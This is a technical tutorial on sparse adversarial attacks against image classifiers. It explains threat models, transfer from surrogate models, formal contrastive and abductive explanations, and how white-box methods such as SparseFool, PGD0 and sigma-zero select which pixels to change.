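# Using white-box sparse attacks to find critical input elements and attack unseen models

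## White-box, black-box and sparse attacks

An adversarial attack deliberately changes a machine-learning model's input to make the model give a wrong answer. A sparse adversarial attack changes only a few elements of the input, such as pixels in a photograph, words in a sentence or frames in a video. An attacker who can inspect the model's internals can compute which elements to change, and so obtain a short list of elements that the model's answer depends on. The attacker can then try using that list to attack a second model whose internals they cannot inspect.

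Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, commonly take colour images of 224 × 224 pixels. Such an image has 50,176 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, so the model receives 150,528 channel values, usually scaled to between 0 and 1.

### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It computes one number per class, the score, and returns the class with the highest score as its label. In the notation of Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, a classifier with K classes computes the scores f₁(x), …, f_K(x) for an input x, and its decision is

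c = arg max_r f_r(x).

Many classifiers also convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one, without changing which class ranks first. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The model is right when the margin is positive, and an attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero.

The gradient of a score with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one for each input value. For the photograph, the list has 150,528 entries, and each gives the rate at which the score changes when that value increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Training also uses gradients, but it takes them with respect to the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image.

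Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, trained a tiny network to round two inputs and compute their logical AND. At the point (1, 0.37) the network outputs 0.11, which rounds to the correct answer, 0. The slope for the second input is very steep there, so raising that input to 0.43 lifts the output to 0.95. The correct answer is still 0, because 0.43 rounds to 0, but the network's output now rounds to 1. The new point is an adversarial example, meaning an input that the model gets wrong even though it is close to one the model gets right and has the same correct answer. The slopes are almost flat where either input is near 0, so an attacker who knows them can skip that region. Photographs have no formula for the correct answer, so researchers rely on a person still recognising the same object.

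A slope describes the effect of a small change, but a sparse attack may turn a pixel from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) proves that the slope's prediction for such a jump can be off by as much as the model's local curvature, which is how sharply its response bends along the way. White-box access therefore gives good hints about which pixels matter, but the attacker still has to check them by running the model.

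### What the attacker can see

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Sparse attacks need less knowledge. For example, the method of Papernot and colleagues requires the network's architecture and trained parameters, which are enough to compute gradients, but not the training data. An attack is black-box when the attacker lacks the parameters, but black-box attackers differ considerably in the information they can get.

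| What the attacker can see | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | Compute exact gradients for any input |
| The target's scores | Measure how far each trial change moves the decision |
| The target's label only | Learn whether a trial change flipped the decision, with no sign of a near miss |
| Nothing but the task | Make an example on another model and send it over blind |

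Someone writing malware to get past a victim's scanner is often in the bottom row, because they never see the scanner's output. Commercial image services tend to fall between the second and third rows, since they return scores for only the few most likely classes. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found only one designed explicitly for services that return only the top scores.

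An attack's success also depends on the attacker's data. NIST uses "gray-box" for attacks with partial knowledge, such as when the attacker has data distributed like the target's training set. Suya and colleagues report that, among attacks that never query the target, the most thoroughly studied are those where the attacker's data, or the data used to train a ready-made model, fully match the target's training distribution. Success can fall considerably without that match. Research papers therefore often report success rates for an attacker with better data than a real outsider would have.

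### Queries and surrogates

A query attack is one way to attack a black box. It sends trial inputs to the target model, which is the model the attacker wants to fool, and uses the outputs to choose the next trial. If the model returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one channel value slightly, recording the change in the score, restoring the value and repeating this for each of the other values. For the photograph, a single estimate takes 150,529 queries, one for each channel value and one for the unchanged image.

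Black-box sparse attacks can also need many queries. Croce and Hein's CornerSearch starts by trying every pixel at the eight extreme colours (each channel either at 0 or at 1). That takes 401,408 queries for the photograph before the attack has combined any two pixels. Later methods need far fewer, and NIST says recent ones typically use under 1,000. *GreedyPixel* (2025), which presents a black-box attack that changes pixels one at a time, allows up to 20,000 in its experiments. But queries cost money, services limit their rate, and a long run of them may raise suspicion. *STROKE* (2026), on black-box attacks that cover small parts of an image, says query efficiency is often the main bottleneck.

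The other way is to develop the attack on a different model. A transfer attack uses a surrogate model, called a substitute in older papers. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) defines this as a model that solves the same classification problem and has parameters the attacker knows. The attacker uses full white-box access to the surrogate to make an adversarial example, then sends the finished example to the target. The example has transferred if it also fools the target. In the purest form, the attacker sends the target no trial queries.

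Hybrid attacks combine a surrogate model with queries to the target. The surrogate can supply a starting point for the query attack or narrow its search space, while the target's outputs guide the remaining steps. For example, a surrogate could supply a list of promising pixels, which would help an attacker choose among hundreds of thousands of possible one-pixel trials.

### Measuring and counting changes

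Researchers limit the size of a change because an unlimited one could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat, which would prove nothing. Let δ be the perturbation, which is the altered image minus the original, and let δᵢⱼ be the change in colour channel j of pixel i. Three measures of the size of δ are the most common.

- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, max |δᵢⱼ|.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary geometric length, the square root of the sum of all δᵢⱼ².
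- ℓ0 is a count: the number of pixels i in which at least one channel has changed.

An ℓ∞ limit allows every value to change slightly. An ℓ2 limit caps the total size of the change, which the attacker can spread across many values or concentrate somewhat in a few. An ℓ0 limit caps only the number of elements that change, and each of them may take any permitted value. The table compares two typical budgets on the photograph: an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, which *GreedyPixel* uses for its comparisons with white-box attacks, and a sparse budget of 50 pixels, which is common for ImageNet.

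| | Every channel value moves by 4/255 | 50 pixels change freely |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.016 | up to 1 |
| ℓ2 | 6.1 | up to 12.2 |
| ℓ0, in pixels | 50,176 | 50 |
| Channel values that differ | 150,528 | up to 150 |

The sparse change can be larger than the dense one by the first two measures, but it is a thousand times smaller by the number of pixels changed. Croce and Hein consider dense changes rather unrealistic outside a computer because they have to alter every pixel, whereas failed pixels, a sticker or dirt on a windscreen all resemble a sparse change. The drawback of sparse changes is their visibility. In Croce and Hein's illustration, an unrestricted sparse attack altered 0.04% of the pixels (about 20 in a 224 × 224 photograph), all of them easy to spot. A version that kept each change too faint to notice altered 2.7% (about 1,350 pixels at the same size).

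A sparse perturbation consists of a support, which is the set of positions that change, and the values the attacker writes there. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses separate notation for the two. Finding a support is a large search problem even before any values are chosen, since there are about 3 × 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 50 pixels out of 50,176. Supports and values may not transfer equally well from one model to another.

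Papers count changed elements in different units. The formula above counts a colour pixel once, however many of its channels change, but some papers count each channel value separately. On the photograph, "50 elements" can therefore mean 50 pixels, with up to 150 channel values, or 50 values in as few as 17 pixels. Percentages are ambiguous in the same way, so "density" will mean the share of pixels unless another unit is given. Percentages also depend on image size. Ten pixels are about 1% of an image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 pictures, but 0.02% of the photograph.

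### What counts as success

An untargeted attack tries to produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack tries to produce one wrong label that the attacker picked in advance. "Targeted" refers to this chosen label, not to the target model, which both kinds of attack have. Every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, but not the other way round, so a 60% success rate is a stronger result for a targeted attack.

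An attack's success rate is the share of altered inputs that achieve its aim. Suya and colleagues describe the usual practice as counting only inputs that the model labelled correctly before they were altered. For a transfer attack, the transfer success rate is the share of inputs that fool the target model, counting only those that the target, not just the surrogate, first labelled correctly. Counting every input overstates the success of weak attacks. For example, if a target mislabels 5% of ordinary images, an attack that changes nothing has a 5% success rate.

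Work on defences often reports robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, so a low number means a strong attack. Other studies set no fixed budget and report how many pixels each successful attack changed. Studies should report both success rate and pixel count, because an attack that always succeeds with 200 pixels is hard to rank against one that succeeds half the time with 20.

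### Two early papers

Two research groups independently discovered gradient-based adversarial examples in 2013. Sparse attacks and surrogates followed soon afterwards in two papers with the same first author, Nicolas Papernot. The 2015 paper, published at a conference in 2016, introduced the saliency-map attack, a white-box attack that uses gradients to rank pixels and changes the highest-ranked ones first. On greyscale 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, it turned a digit into a chosen wrong digit in 97% of attempts and changed on average 4.02% of the 784 pixels, about 32.

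In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016, published 2017), Papernot, Jha and colleagues then attacked models they could not inspect. They sent images to a target model, trained a surrogate on the labels it returned, and used the surrogate to make adversarial examples. The attack used only labels, and the researchers discarded the probabilities that Amazon's service returned, although NIST describes the queries as score-based. A digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, misclassified 84.24% of the examples. This figure includes digits the classifier would have misread without the attack, but they change the result little because its error rate on clean images was about 5%.

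That well-known figure comes from a dense attack, which shifts pixels across the whole image by up to 0.3 of the full range. The same researchers also tried the saliency-map attack on a target they had trained themselves. When the attack changed 56 pixels (7.14% of the image), the target misclassified 14.70% of the examples, averaged over several surrogates. At 224 pixels the rate was 55.53%. Changing 32 pixels was enough to fool a network the attackers could inspect, but changing seven times as many fooled an unseen network only about half the time. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different networks.

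A white-box sparse attack on a surrogate model finds which input positions to change and what values to write there. How much does this help in attacking a target model whose internals are hidden, and do the positions help without the values?

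## What makes an input element critical

Researchers use at least four tests of whether an input element matters to a model's decision, and an element can pass one and fail another. A sparse attack returns a short list of elements that may pass only some of these tests. An attacker who wants to reuse the list on a second model needs to know which tests its elements have passed.

### Four definitions

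In what follows, x is the original input, c is the model's decision on x, and S is a set of input positions.

The simplest test counts an element as critical if the score's gradient with respect to that element is large in magnitude at x. It evaluates each element separately and doesn't account for how far the score is from the point where the decision changes.

For an input x with decision c, a contrastive explanation is a set S of elements that can be changed to alter the decision, where no smaller set inside S has the same property. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) treats such a set as the answer to a "Why not?" question, such as why an applicant did not get a loan. A successful sparse attack changes the decision, so the positions it changes must include a contrastive explanation. If no successful attack changes fewer positions,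 then the full set of changed positions is a contrastive explanation.

An abductive explanation answers the question "Why?" with a set S of elements of the input x that guarantees the decision c. S qualifies if every input that matches x on S receives the decision c, and if dropping any element from S would lose this guarantee. Because the guarantee covers every matching input, it is much harder to establish than a set's ability to change the decision, which a single input can prove.

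Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, measure importance by the size of the change that an attacker needs. For a set S they define

ε(S) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ c and δ is zero outside S,

where f(x + δ) is the decision on the altered input. A low ε(S) means that small changes confined to S can flip the decision. They also compute the same quantity for all the positions outside S, which should be high if S contains most of what matters. Earlier evaluations "removed" elements by setting them to a reference value, such as black. Hsieh and colleagues object that this favours bright pixels, because blackening them is a large change, and that explanations tuned to such a test often miss dark objects such as a dark-coloured dog.

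This measure adds sizes to the yes-or-no conditions in the contrastive and abductive definitions. S contains a contrastive explanation if some permitted perturbation inside S flips the decision, and an abductive explanation if no permitted perturbation outside S flips it.

### A classifier with four features

Consider a classifier with four features, each either 0 or 1, and weights 3, 2, 2 and 1. It adds up the weights of the features that equal 1 and returns "positive" if the sum is at least 4.5. When all four features are 1, the sum is 8. An attacker who wants to change the decision has to switch off features with a combined weight of at least 4. The decision is guaranteed only if features with a combined weight of at least 5 stay on.

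The contrastive explanations are therefore {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {2,3}, and the abductive explanations are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3,4}. The table also includes the measure of Hsieh and colleagues. In the table's last two columns, the features may take any value between 0 and 1, which changes neither list of explanations. The figures are ℓ2 lengths, and a successful perturbation must be very slightly longer than the figure shown.

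| Set | Contrastive? | Abductive? | Smallest perturbation inside the set | Smallest perturbation outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | yes | yes | 0.97 | none works |
| {1,3} | yes | yes | 0.97 | none works |
| {1,4} | yes | no | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| {2,3} | yes | no | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| {2,3,4} | no, feature 4 is unnecessary | yes | 1.17 | none works |
| {1} | no | no | none works | 1.17 |

Feature 1 has the steepest slope, but switching it off leaves a sum of 5 and the same decision. Feature 4 has the shallowest slope, yet it belongs to {1,4}, an attack that uses as few features as any other. Changing features 1 and 4 can change the decision, but keeping them fixed does not guarantee the original decision, because switching off features 2 and 3 brings the sum down to 4. All four contrastive explanations contain two features, but changing the decision takes a perturbation over a quarter longer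 within {2,3} than within {1,2}.

The slopes of this classifier are the same everywhere, so an attacker who switches off the steepest features first finds a shortest attack. Gradients are less reliable when features interact. Suppose a model's score is the product of two inputs, and the model returns "positive" when the score exceeds 0.5. If both inputs are 0, raising either one alone leaves the product at 0, so both slopes are zero. Raising both inputs to 1 flips the decision. The only contrastive explanation is therefore {1,2}, but the gradient does not reveal it. Decision trees are a more extreme case. Their outputs move in steps, so their slopes are zero almost everywhere, but they have contrastive explanations like any other classifier.

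The gradient does better on real networks than one might expect from these examples. Hsieh and colleagues ranked input elements by several methods, took ever larger sets from the top of each ranking, and summarised the resulting values of ε(S) in one number, where lower is better. On ImageNet, ranking by plain gradient scored 45.5, a random ranking scored 56.1, and their own method, which searches for sets that minimise ε(S), scored 44.0. The popular method SHAP, which estimates each element's contribution to the output, scored 60.0, worse than random. On handwritten digits, the gradient scored 91.7, their method 82.8 and a random ranking 193.8. These scores are averages over only 100 inputs, and the researchers estimated ε with an attack that may miss the smallest perturbation. Still, a high gradient seems to be a fair guide to where small changes are effective.

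The same experiments show that critical elements can lie outside the object. For a handwritten 7, they include black background pixels, because turning those pixels white could make the digit look like a 4 or a 0. Which elements are critical also depends on the alternative class. When the researchers asked why the model had not labelled a 7 as a 9, the method selected the upper left of the image, where extra white pixels would close the loop of a 9. When they asked why the label was not 2, it selected the lower right, where a 2 has its horizontal stroke. A targeted and an untargeted attack on the same image can therefore have different critical elements.

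### The hitting-set duality

The contrastive and abductive explanations of a decision determine each other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any element would break this property. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. Their proof relies on Raymond Reiter's 1987 theorem about diagnosing faulty systems, but there is also a short direct proof.

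Fixing the elements of an abductive explanation S guarantees the decision. If S shared no element with some contrastive explanation C, changing the elements of C could flip the decision while S stayed fixed. S must therefore contain at least one element of every contrastive explanation.

Now suppose that S hits every contrastive explanation, but some input matches x on S and receives a different decision. The positions where this input differs from x are enough to change the decision, so they include a contrastive explanation. S hits that explanation, so the input must differ from x somewhere in S, which is a contradiction. The sets that guarantee the decision are therefore exactly the sets that hit every contrastive explanation, so the smallest sets of each kind are also the same. The same reasoning works with the roles exchanged.

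In the four-feature classifier, {2,3,4} hits {1,2} through feature 2, {1,3} through feature 3, {1,4} through feature 4, and {2,3} through both features. Without feature 4 it would not hit {1,4}, so feature 4 appears in an abductive explanation even though it has the smallest weight.

If changing one pixel can flip the decision, that pixel is a contrastive explanation by itself, and every abductive explanation must include it. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) makes this point about one-pixel attacks. Conversely, any element that appears in every abductive explanation can flip the decision alone. In the four-feature classifier, no single feature can flip the decision.

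Another consequence, given in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022), is that an element belongs to at least one abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to at least one contrastive explanation. The two definitions therefore include the same elements overall, but they group them into explanations differently.

The duality covers changes to any other decision, as in an untargeted attack. Ignatiev and colleagues note that it does not extend to contrastive explanations for one chosen class. For example, fixing a set of pixels that hits every way of turning a 7 into a 9 guarantees only that the label will not become 9.

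### More than one smallest attack

The four-feature classifier has four attacks of the smallest possible size. A solver that looks for a smallest attack returns one of them, and which one may depend only on the order in which it tries the features. The decision therefore has no unique set of critical elements. Two of the attacks, {1,4} and {2,3}, share no features. An analyst who received {1,4} for one model and {2,3} for another might conclude that the models rely on different features, although the models could be identical.

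Such ties are common in trained models. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) examined 3,755 predictions by ensembles of decision trees on 21 tabular data sets. For each prediction, they tried to list every altered input that changed the decision with the fewest changed features, counting values as the same if the trees did not distinguish between them. Among the 3,327 predictions for which the search finished within five minutes, the median was 19 such inputs and the maximum was 17,697. The other 428 predictions may well have had more. Some of these inputs change the same features to different values, so the number of distinct feature sets is smaller.

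Listing every explanation avoids choosing one arbitrarily. Ignatiev and colleagues computed all abductive and contrastive explanations for tree ensembles on six data sets. Decisions on the German credit data had an average of 59 abductive and 67 contrastive explanations, while those on a lending data set had 1.8 and 2.0. With a full list, an analyst can count how often each element appears, which a single attack cannot show. In the four-feature classifier, features 1 to 4 appear in 3, 2, 2 and 1 of the contrastive explanations, and these counts happen to equal the features' weights.

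The researchers also used such counts on images. They trained a tree ensemble to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones, and found that for one real digit, changing a single pixel near the edge of the image was enough to change the classification. The generator tended to leave a few grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to rely on them. For each of 100 images, they collected the pixels in its 100 smallest contrastive explanations, about 60 pixels on average, and compared them with the same number of top-ranked pixels from SHAP. The overlap was 40%, compared with about 8% for two random selections of that size, so the methods agree to some extent but differ on most of the pixels.

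The smallest attack also gives little idea of how many elements support a decision. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva trained small neural networks, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, on the same 21 data sets, which have between 7 and 60 features. The contrastive explanations they extracted had a median of one feature and the abductive explanations a median of 15, so changing one well-chosen feature was typically enough to alter a decision, but guaranteeing the decision typically meant fixing 15.

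### Positions, values and context

A contrastive explanation lists positions where some choice of values changes the decision, but it does not specify those values. This hardly matters in the four-feature classifier, because a feature that equals 1 can only become 0. A colour pixel, however, has millions of possible values, and perhaps only a few of them change the decision. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* notes that a contrastive explanation enables a change of decision but does not guarantee one.

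To guarantee the new decision, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva specify the new values as well as the positions, and list the unchanged elements that must keep their current values. Their example is a classifier with three binary features that returns 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or if feature 3 is 1. The input (1, 0, 0) receives 0. Switching on feature 3 gives 1 regardless of the other features' values, while switching on feature 2 gives 1 only if feature 1 stays on. Both {2} and {3} are contrastive explanations, but the sets alone don't show that {2} depends on feature 1.

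The researchers prove that adding the values and the fixed elements never requires a different minimal set of changed positions, so any contrastive explanation can serve as the starting point for such a guarantee. But the guarantee holds only for the model it was computed for. An attacker who reuses only the positions on another model drops both the values and the conditions under which they worked.

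### Limiting the distance

The definitions so far let an element take any permitted value. Many attacks allow only inputs within some distance of the original, to keep the change faint. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) adapts both definitions to this case. A distance-restricted contrastive explanation requires an input with a different decision within distance ε of x, and a distance-restricted abductive explanation guarantees the decision only within that distance. The hitting-set duality still holds, because the same proof works when all inputs are restricted to that distance.

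Limiting how far each feature can move can change the explanations drastically. Suppose the four features again take any value between 0 and 1, but each can move by at most 0.5. Changing any two features now lowers the sum by at most 2.5, which is less than the 3.5 needed, so none of the four earlier attacks works. Even changing features 1, 2 and 3 together only lowers the sum to 4.5, which still counts as positive. The only contrastive explanation is now the set of all four features. By the duality, each single feature is now an abductive explanation, since an attack that needs all four features fails as soon as one is fixed.

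Tight limits on each change tend to increase the number of elements an attack must alter and reduce the number that must stay fixed to guarantee the prediction. In Croce and Hein's illustration, for example, the attack needed far more pixels once each change had to be too faint to notice.

Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with three features that can take any real value. The classifier returns 1 if x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃, and the input is (1, 1, 1). Without a limit on the changes, a large enough change to any one feature flips the decision, so the only abductive explanation is {1,2,3}. If the changes may add up to at most 1, features 2 and 3 cannot change enough to flip the decision on their own. The attacker can still flip it by setting x₁ to 0 or 2, so {1} becomes the only explanation of either kind. Features 2 and 3 can flip the decision on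 their own only when the total allowed change exceeds 2.

A set of elements that can change the decision can still do so at a higher limit, but part of the set may become unnecessary. Huang and Marques-Silva describe a classifier with two features that an attacker can flip by lowering both from 1 to 0.5, or by lowering either one to 0. At a limit of 0.5 per feature, the only contrastive explanation is {1,2}. At a limit of 1, {1} and {2} are each contrastive explanations, so {1,2} is no longer minimal. This example contradicts their claim that the number of abductive explanations never falls as the limit grows. By the duality, there are two at 0.5, {1} and {2}, but only one at 1, {1,2}. A list of critical elements therefore means little without the limit used to compute it.

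### Why exact answers are hard to compute

A set guarantees a decision only if no input breaks the guarantee. Software called a verifier can check this for a neural network by either finding such an input or proving that none exists. Bassan and Katz point out that this problem is NP-complete. The running time of every known method can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Finding one abductive explanation takes one verifier query per element. The procedure starts with every element fixed and releases them one at a time, fixing an element again if its release would let the decision change. In the four-feature classifier, releasing the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives {2,3,4}, while the reverse order gives {1,2}. Both are minimal (no feature can be dropped), but only {1,2} is a minimum (no explanation has fewer features).

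A minimum is much harder to find. Because of the duality, one way is to collect the contrastive explanations and then find the smallest set that contains at least one element from each. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that this is often faster than a direct search. But there may be exponentially many contrastive explanations, and finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, although modern solvers can often handle it.

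Bassan and Katz only approximate the smallest abductive explanation. They search for single elements and pairs that can flip the decision, and use them to compute a lower bound on the size of any abductive explanation. In the four-feature classifier, every contrastive explanation is a pair, and it takes at least two features to include one from each pair, so the lower bound equals the true minimum. If the procedure found an explanation with seven elements and a lower bound of five, the explanation would be at most 7/5 times the size of the smallest one.

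The difficulty of computing explanations depends on the type of model. For a decision tree with binary features, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to compute all contrastive explanations in time polynomial in the number of features and the size of the tree. For a decision list, which is an ordered series of if-then rules, *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) proves that finding even one abductive explanation is NP-hard.

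For neural networks, size is the main obstacle. Huang and Marques-Silva report that earlier exact methods could handle a few tens of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. By limiting the distance and using a verifier, they computed abductive explanations for aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 such units and five inputs each. They allowed up to 80 minutes per query. If a query runs out of time, the procedure can keep that element fixed, which preserves the guarantee but may leave unnecessary elements in the set. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the same procedure would need 150,528 queries, one per channel value, on a far larger network.

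Attacks avoid most of this computation because they only have to find one input that works. When an attack succeeds, a single run of the model confirms that changing the chosen positions is enough to alter the decision. A failed attack is inconclusive, since a better one might have succeeded. For large image classifiers, researchers therefore rely on heuristic searches, which give an upper limit on the number of pixels needed but don't show whether fewer would be enough.

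## How white-box sparse attacks find the elements

For an input x with the correct label c, a sparse attack looks for the perturbation δ that solves this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₀ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ c and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

Here ‖δ‖₀ is the ℓ0 count, and the last condition keeps every value in the altered image valid. Attacks on large image classifiers replace this problem with an easier one, and the choice of replacement affects which elements they return.

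### Why the problem is hard

A method that always found the minimum count would also determine whether any valid input changes the decision. Verifiers face that same task, which is NP-complete, so finding the minimum is at least as hard. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) also calls the problem NP-hard and cites a 1997 paper on greedy approximation by Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda.

An attack can't directly use gradients to reduce the number of changed elements. If it shrinks one element's change from 0.3 to 0.2, the count stays the same, so its slope is zero. The count jumps down by one only when a change reaches exactly zero.

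If the margin were linear, an attacker could rank the elements by how far each can lower it within its valid range, then change them in that order. In a neural network, changing one element alters the margin's slope with respect to the others, so a ranking made at the original image becomes less accurate with every change.

Sparse attacks are either minimum-norm or fixed-budget. Minimum-norm attacks try to find the fewest elements they can change in each image to make the model err. Fixed-budget attacks try to make the model err by changing at most k elements, so an attacker who wants a small set has to rerun them with smaller values of k.

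### Adding pixels greedily, then pruning

The saliency-map attack of 2015 picks its pixels greedily. For a chosen wrong class t, it gives element i the score

S_i = (∂F_t/∂x_i) · |Σ_{r≠t} ∂F_r/∂x_i|,

where F_r is the network's output for class r. The score is zero unless raising the element increases the output for t and decreases the sum of the other outputs. Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs of pixels, changes the best pair, recomputes the gradients and repeats. A 224 × 224 photograph has about 11 billion pairs of channel values. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, in *SparseFool*, left the attack out of their ImageNet experiments because searching all the pairs cost too much.

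A simplified version with single pixels shows how a greedy step works. Suppose a greyscale image has four pixels and the margin is 1.0 and linear, so the slopes stay fixed.

| Pixel | Value | Slope of the margin | Useful change available | Most it can lower the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −4 | up by 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | down by 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −1 | up by 0.7 | 0.7 |
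| 4 | 0.8 | 2 | down by 0.8 | 1.6 |

The greedy rule picks pixel 1 first because it has the steepest slope. Raising it to 1 lowers the margin to 0.6, and the label stays the same. Pixel 4 has the next steepest slope. Lowering it to 0 takes the margin to −1.0, and the attack succeeds with two changed pixels. Changing pixel 4 alone would have been enough, but the rule picked pixel 1 first even though it was already almost white and had little room to change.

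Pruning can correct this mistake. If the attack restores pixel 1 to 0.9, the margin rises only to −0.6 and the label is still wrong, so the attack can drop pixel 1. GreedyFool (2020) combines both stages. It first adds pixels according to their gradients, favoring places where a separately trained generator network predicts that changes will be hard to see. It then drops the pixels that turn out to matter least.

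The ℓ0 attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017 relies on pruning alone. It starts with every pixel free to change and finds a perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm. It then scores each pixel's contribution by multiplying the gradient by the change, fixes the lowest-scoring pixels at their original values, and attacks again with the rest. It stops when it can no longer find an adversarial example.

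Both approaches depend on their early decisions. Croce and Hein point out that repeatedly making the most effective single change works badly if the first few choices are poor. Pruning can instead discard a useful pixel too early, because a pixel that contributes little while thousands of others are changing may be valuable once only 20 are left.

### Minimising the total change

SparseFool, published in 2019, replaces the count of changed elements with the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. It also treats the decision boundary as flat near the image. Modas and colleagues justify this with earlier findings that the boundaries of modern networks curve little, on average, close to real images.

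The attack first runs DeepFool, an ℓ2 attack, to find a nearby point x_B on the boundary. It computes w, the gradient at x_B of the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, and then solves

minimise ‖δ‖₁ subject to wᵀ(x + δ) = wᵀx_B and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

The equation describes the flat approximation of the boundary. Along it, each unit of change in element i is worth |w_i|, so the cheapest solution puts as much change as possible into the element with the largest |w_i|. SparseFool calculates how far that element d would have to move to reach the boundary alone,

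δ_d = |wᵀ(x − x_B)| / |w_d| · sign(w_d),

and clips the result to the valid range. If the boundary is still out of reach, the attack leaves that element at its limit and moves on to the next largest |w_i|.

In the four-pixel example, pixel 1 would have to rise by 0.25 but can rise by only 0.1, so pixel 4 also has to fall by 0.3, to 0.5. The total change is 0.4. Changing pixel 4 alone would take a fall of 0.5, so minimising the ℓ1 norm gives the two-pixel solution. Minimising the ℓ1 norm usually leads to few changes, but not always the fewest.

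A sparse attack has to keep pixel values within the valid range during its search. Modas and colleagues found that an ℓ1 attack without this limit fooled a VGG-16 network on almost every ImageNet image by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels. When they clipped the results to valid values afterwards, the success rate fell to 13%. Clipping has little effect on a dense attack because few of its small changes leave the valid range, but it weakens a sparse attack by shrinking the few large changes that the attack depends on.

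Because the boundary is only locally flat, the first attempt often fails to move the image across it. SparseFool then repeats the procedure from the new point. It can also aim beyond the boundary, which takes fewer repetitions but changes more pixels.

On CIFAR-10, SparseFool needed 2.4 times fewer pixels than the saliency-map attack and ran 15.5 times faster. The one-pixel attack, an evolutionary search without gradients, needed even fewer pixels there but took 270 times as long. Modas and colleagues acknowledge that SparseFool's solutions are often suboptimal and say they accepted this in exchange for speed.

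### Projecting onto a budget

Projected gradient descent, a standard dense attack, takes a step that increases the model's error and then moves the result to the nearest point within the attack's limits. Croce and Hein adapted it to change at most k pixels and called the result PGD₀.

For a proposed image y, PGD₀ first clips every value to the valid range, giving z*. It then computes for each pixel i

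φ_i = Σ_j (y_ij − x_ij)² − Σ_j (y_ij − z*_ij)²,

where j runs over the colour channels. The attack keeps the k pixels with the largest φ_i and restores the rest. The second sum reduces the priority of pixels that the attack tried to push out of range. For example, suppose a step proposes raising one grey pixel from 0.9 to 1.5 and another from 0.3 to 0.7. The first has the larger proposed change, but its φ is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11, while the second has 0.16. With a budget of one pixel, PGD₀ keeps the second.

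This projection finds the nearest permitted image exactly, but the attack can still get stuck. Each projection erases the changes to all pixels outside the current k, so a new pixel can enter the set only by overtaking a current one in a single step, even if many earlier steps also favoured it. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) says that PGD₀ is very likely to end in a local maximum, where no small step improves the attack although better solutions exist elsewhere.

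Their own method keeps positions and values separate. It writes the perturbation as δ = p ⊙ m, where p holds a proposed change for every channel value, m is a mask of zeros and ones over the pixels, and ⊙ multiplies the two element by element. A second array, m̃, holds a continuous score for each pixel. Each iteration updates both parts:

- p moves by a fixed step α in the direction given by the sign of the gradient, and stays within the valid range.
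- m̃ moves by β times its gradient, scaled to length one. The attack then sets m to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and to 0 for the others.

A pixel outside the mask can now gain score over many iterations until it enters, which PGD₀ does not allow. But where m is 0, the gradient for p is also 0, so the attack never improves the proposed values of pixels outside the mask. Zhong and Liu therefore run a second version, which computes the gradient as if every pixel were partly switched on, in proportion to its score. They find that the exact gradient is better for refining the current set of pixels, while the approximate one is better for exploring other sets. If the attack has not succeeded and the mask stays the same for three consecutive iterations, the method draws new random scores.

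### Smoothing the count

Cinà and colleagues keep the count in the objective but make it smooth enough for gradients. Their attack, σ-zero, replaces ‖δ‖₀ with

ℓ̂₀(δ) = Σ_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ),

where σ is 0.001. A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91, and a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. The slope is steepest for changes of about 0.02 and almost flat for large ones. The penalty therefore pushes small changes towards zero and hardly affects large ones. The ℓ1 norm, by contrast, pushes every change towards zero equally hard.

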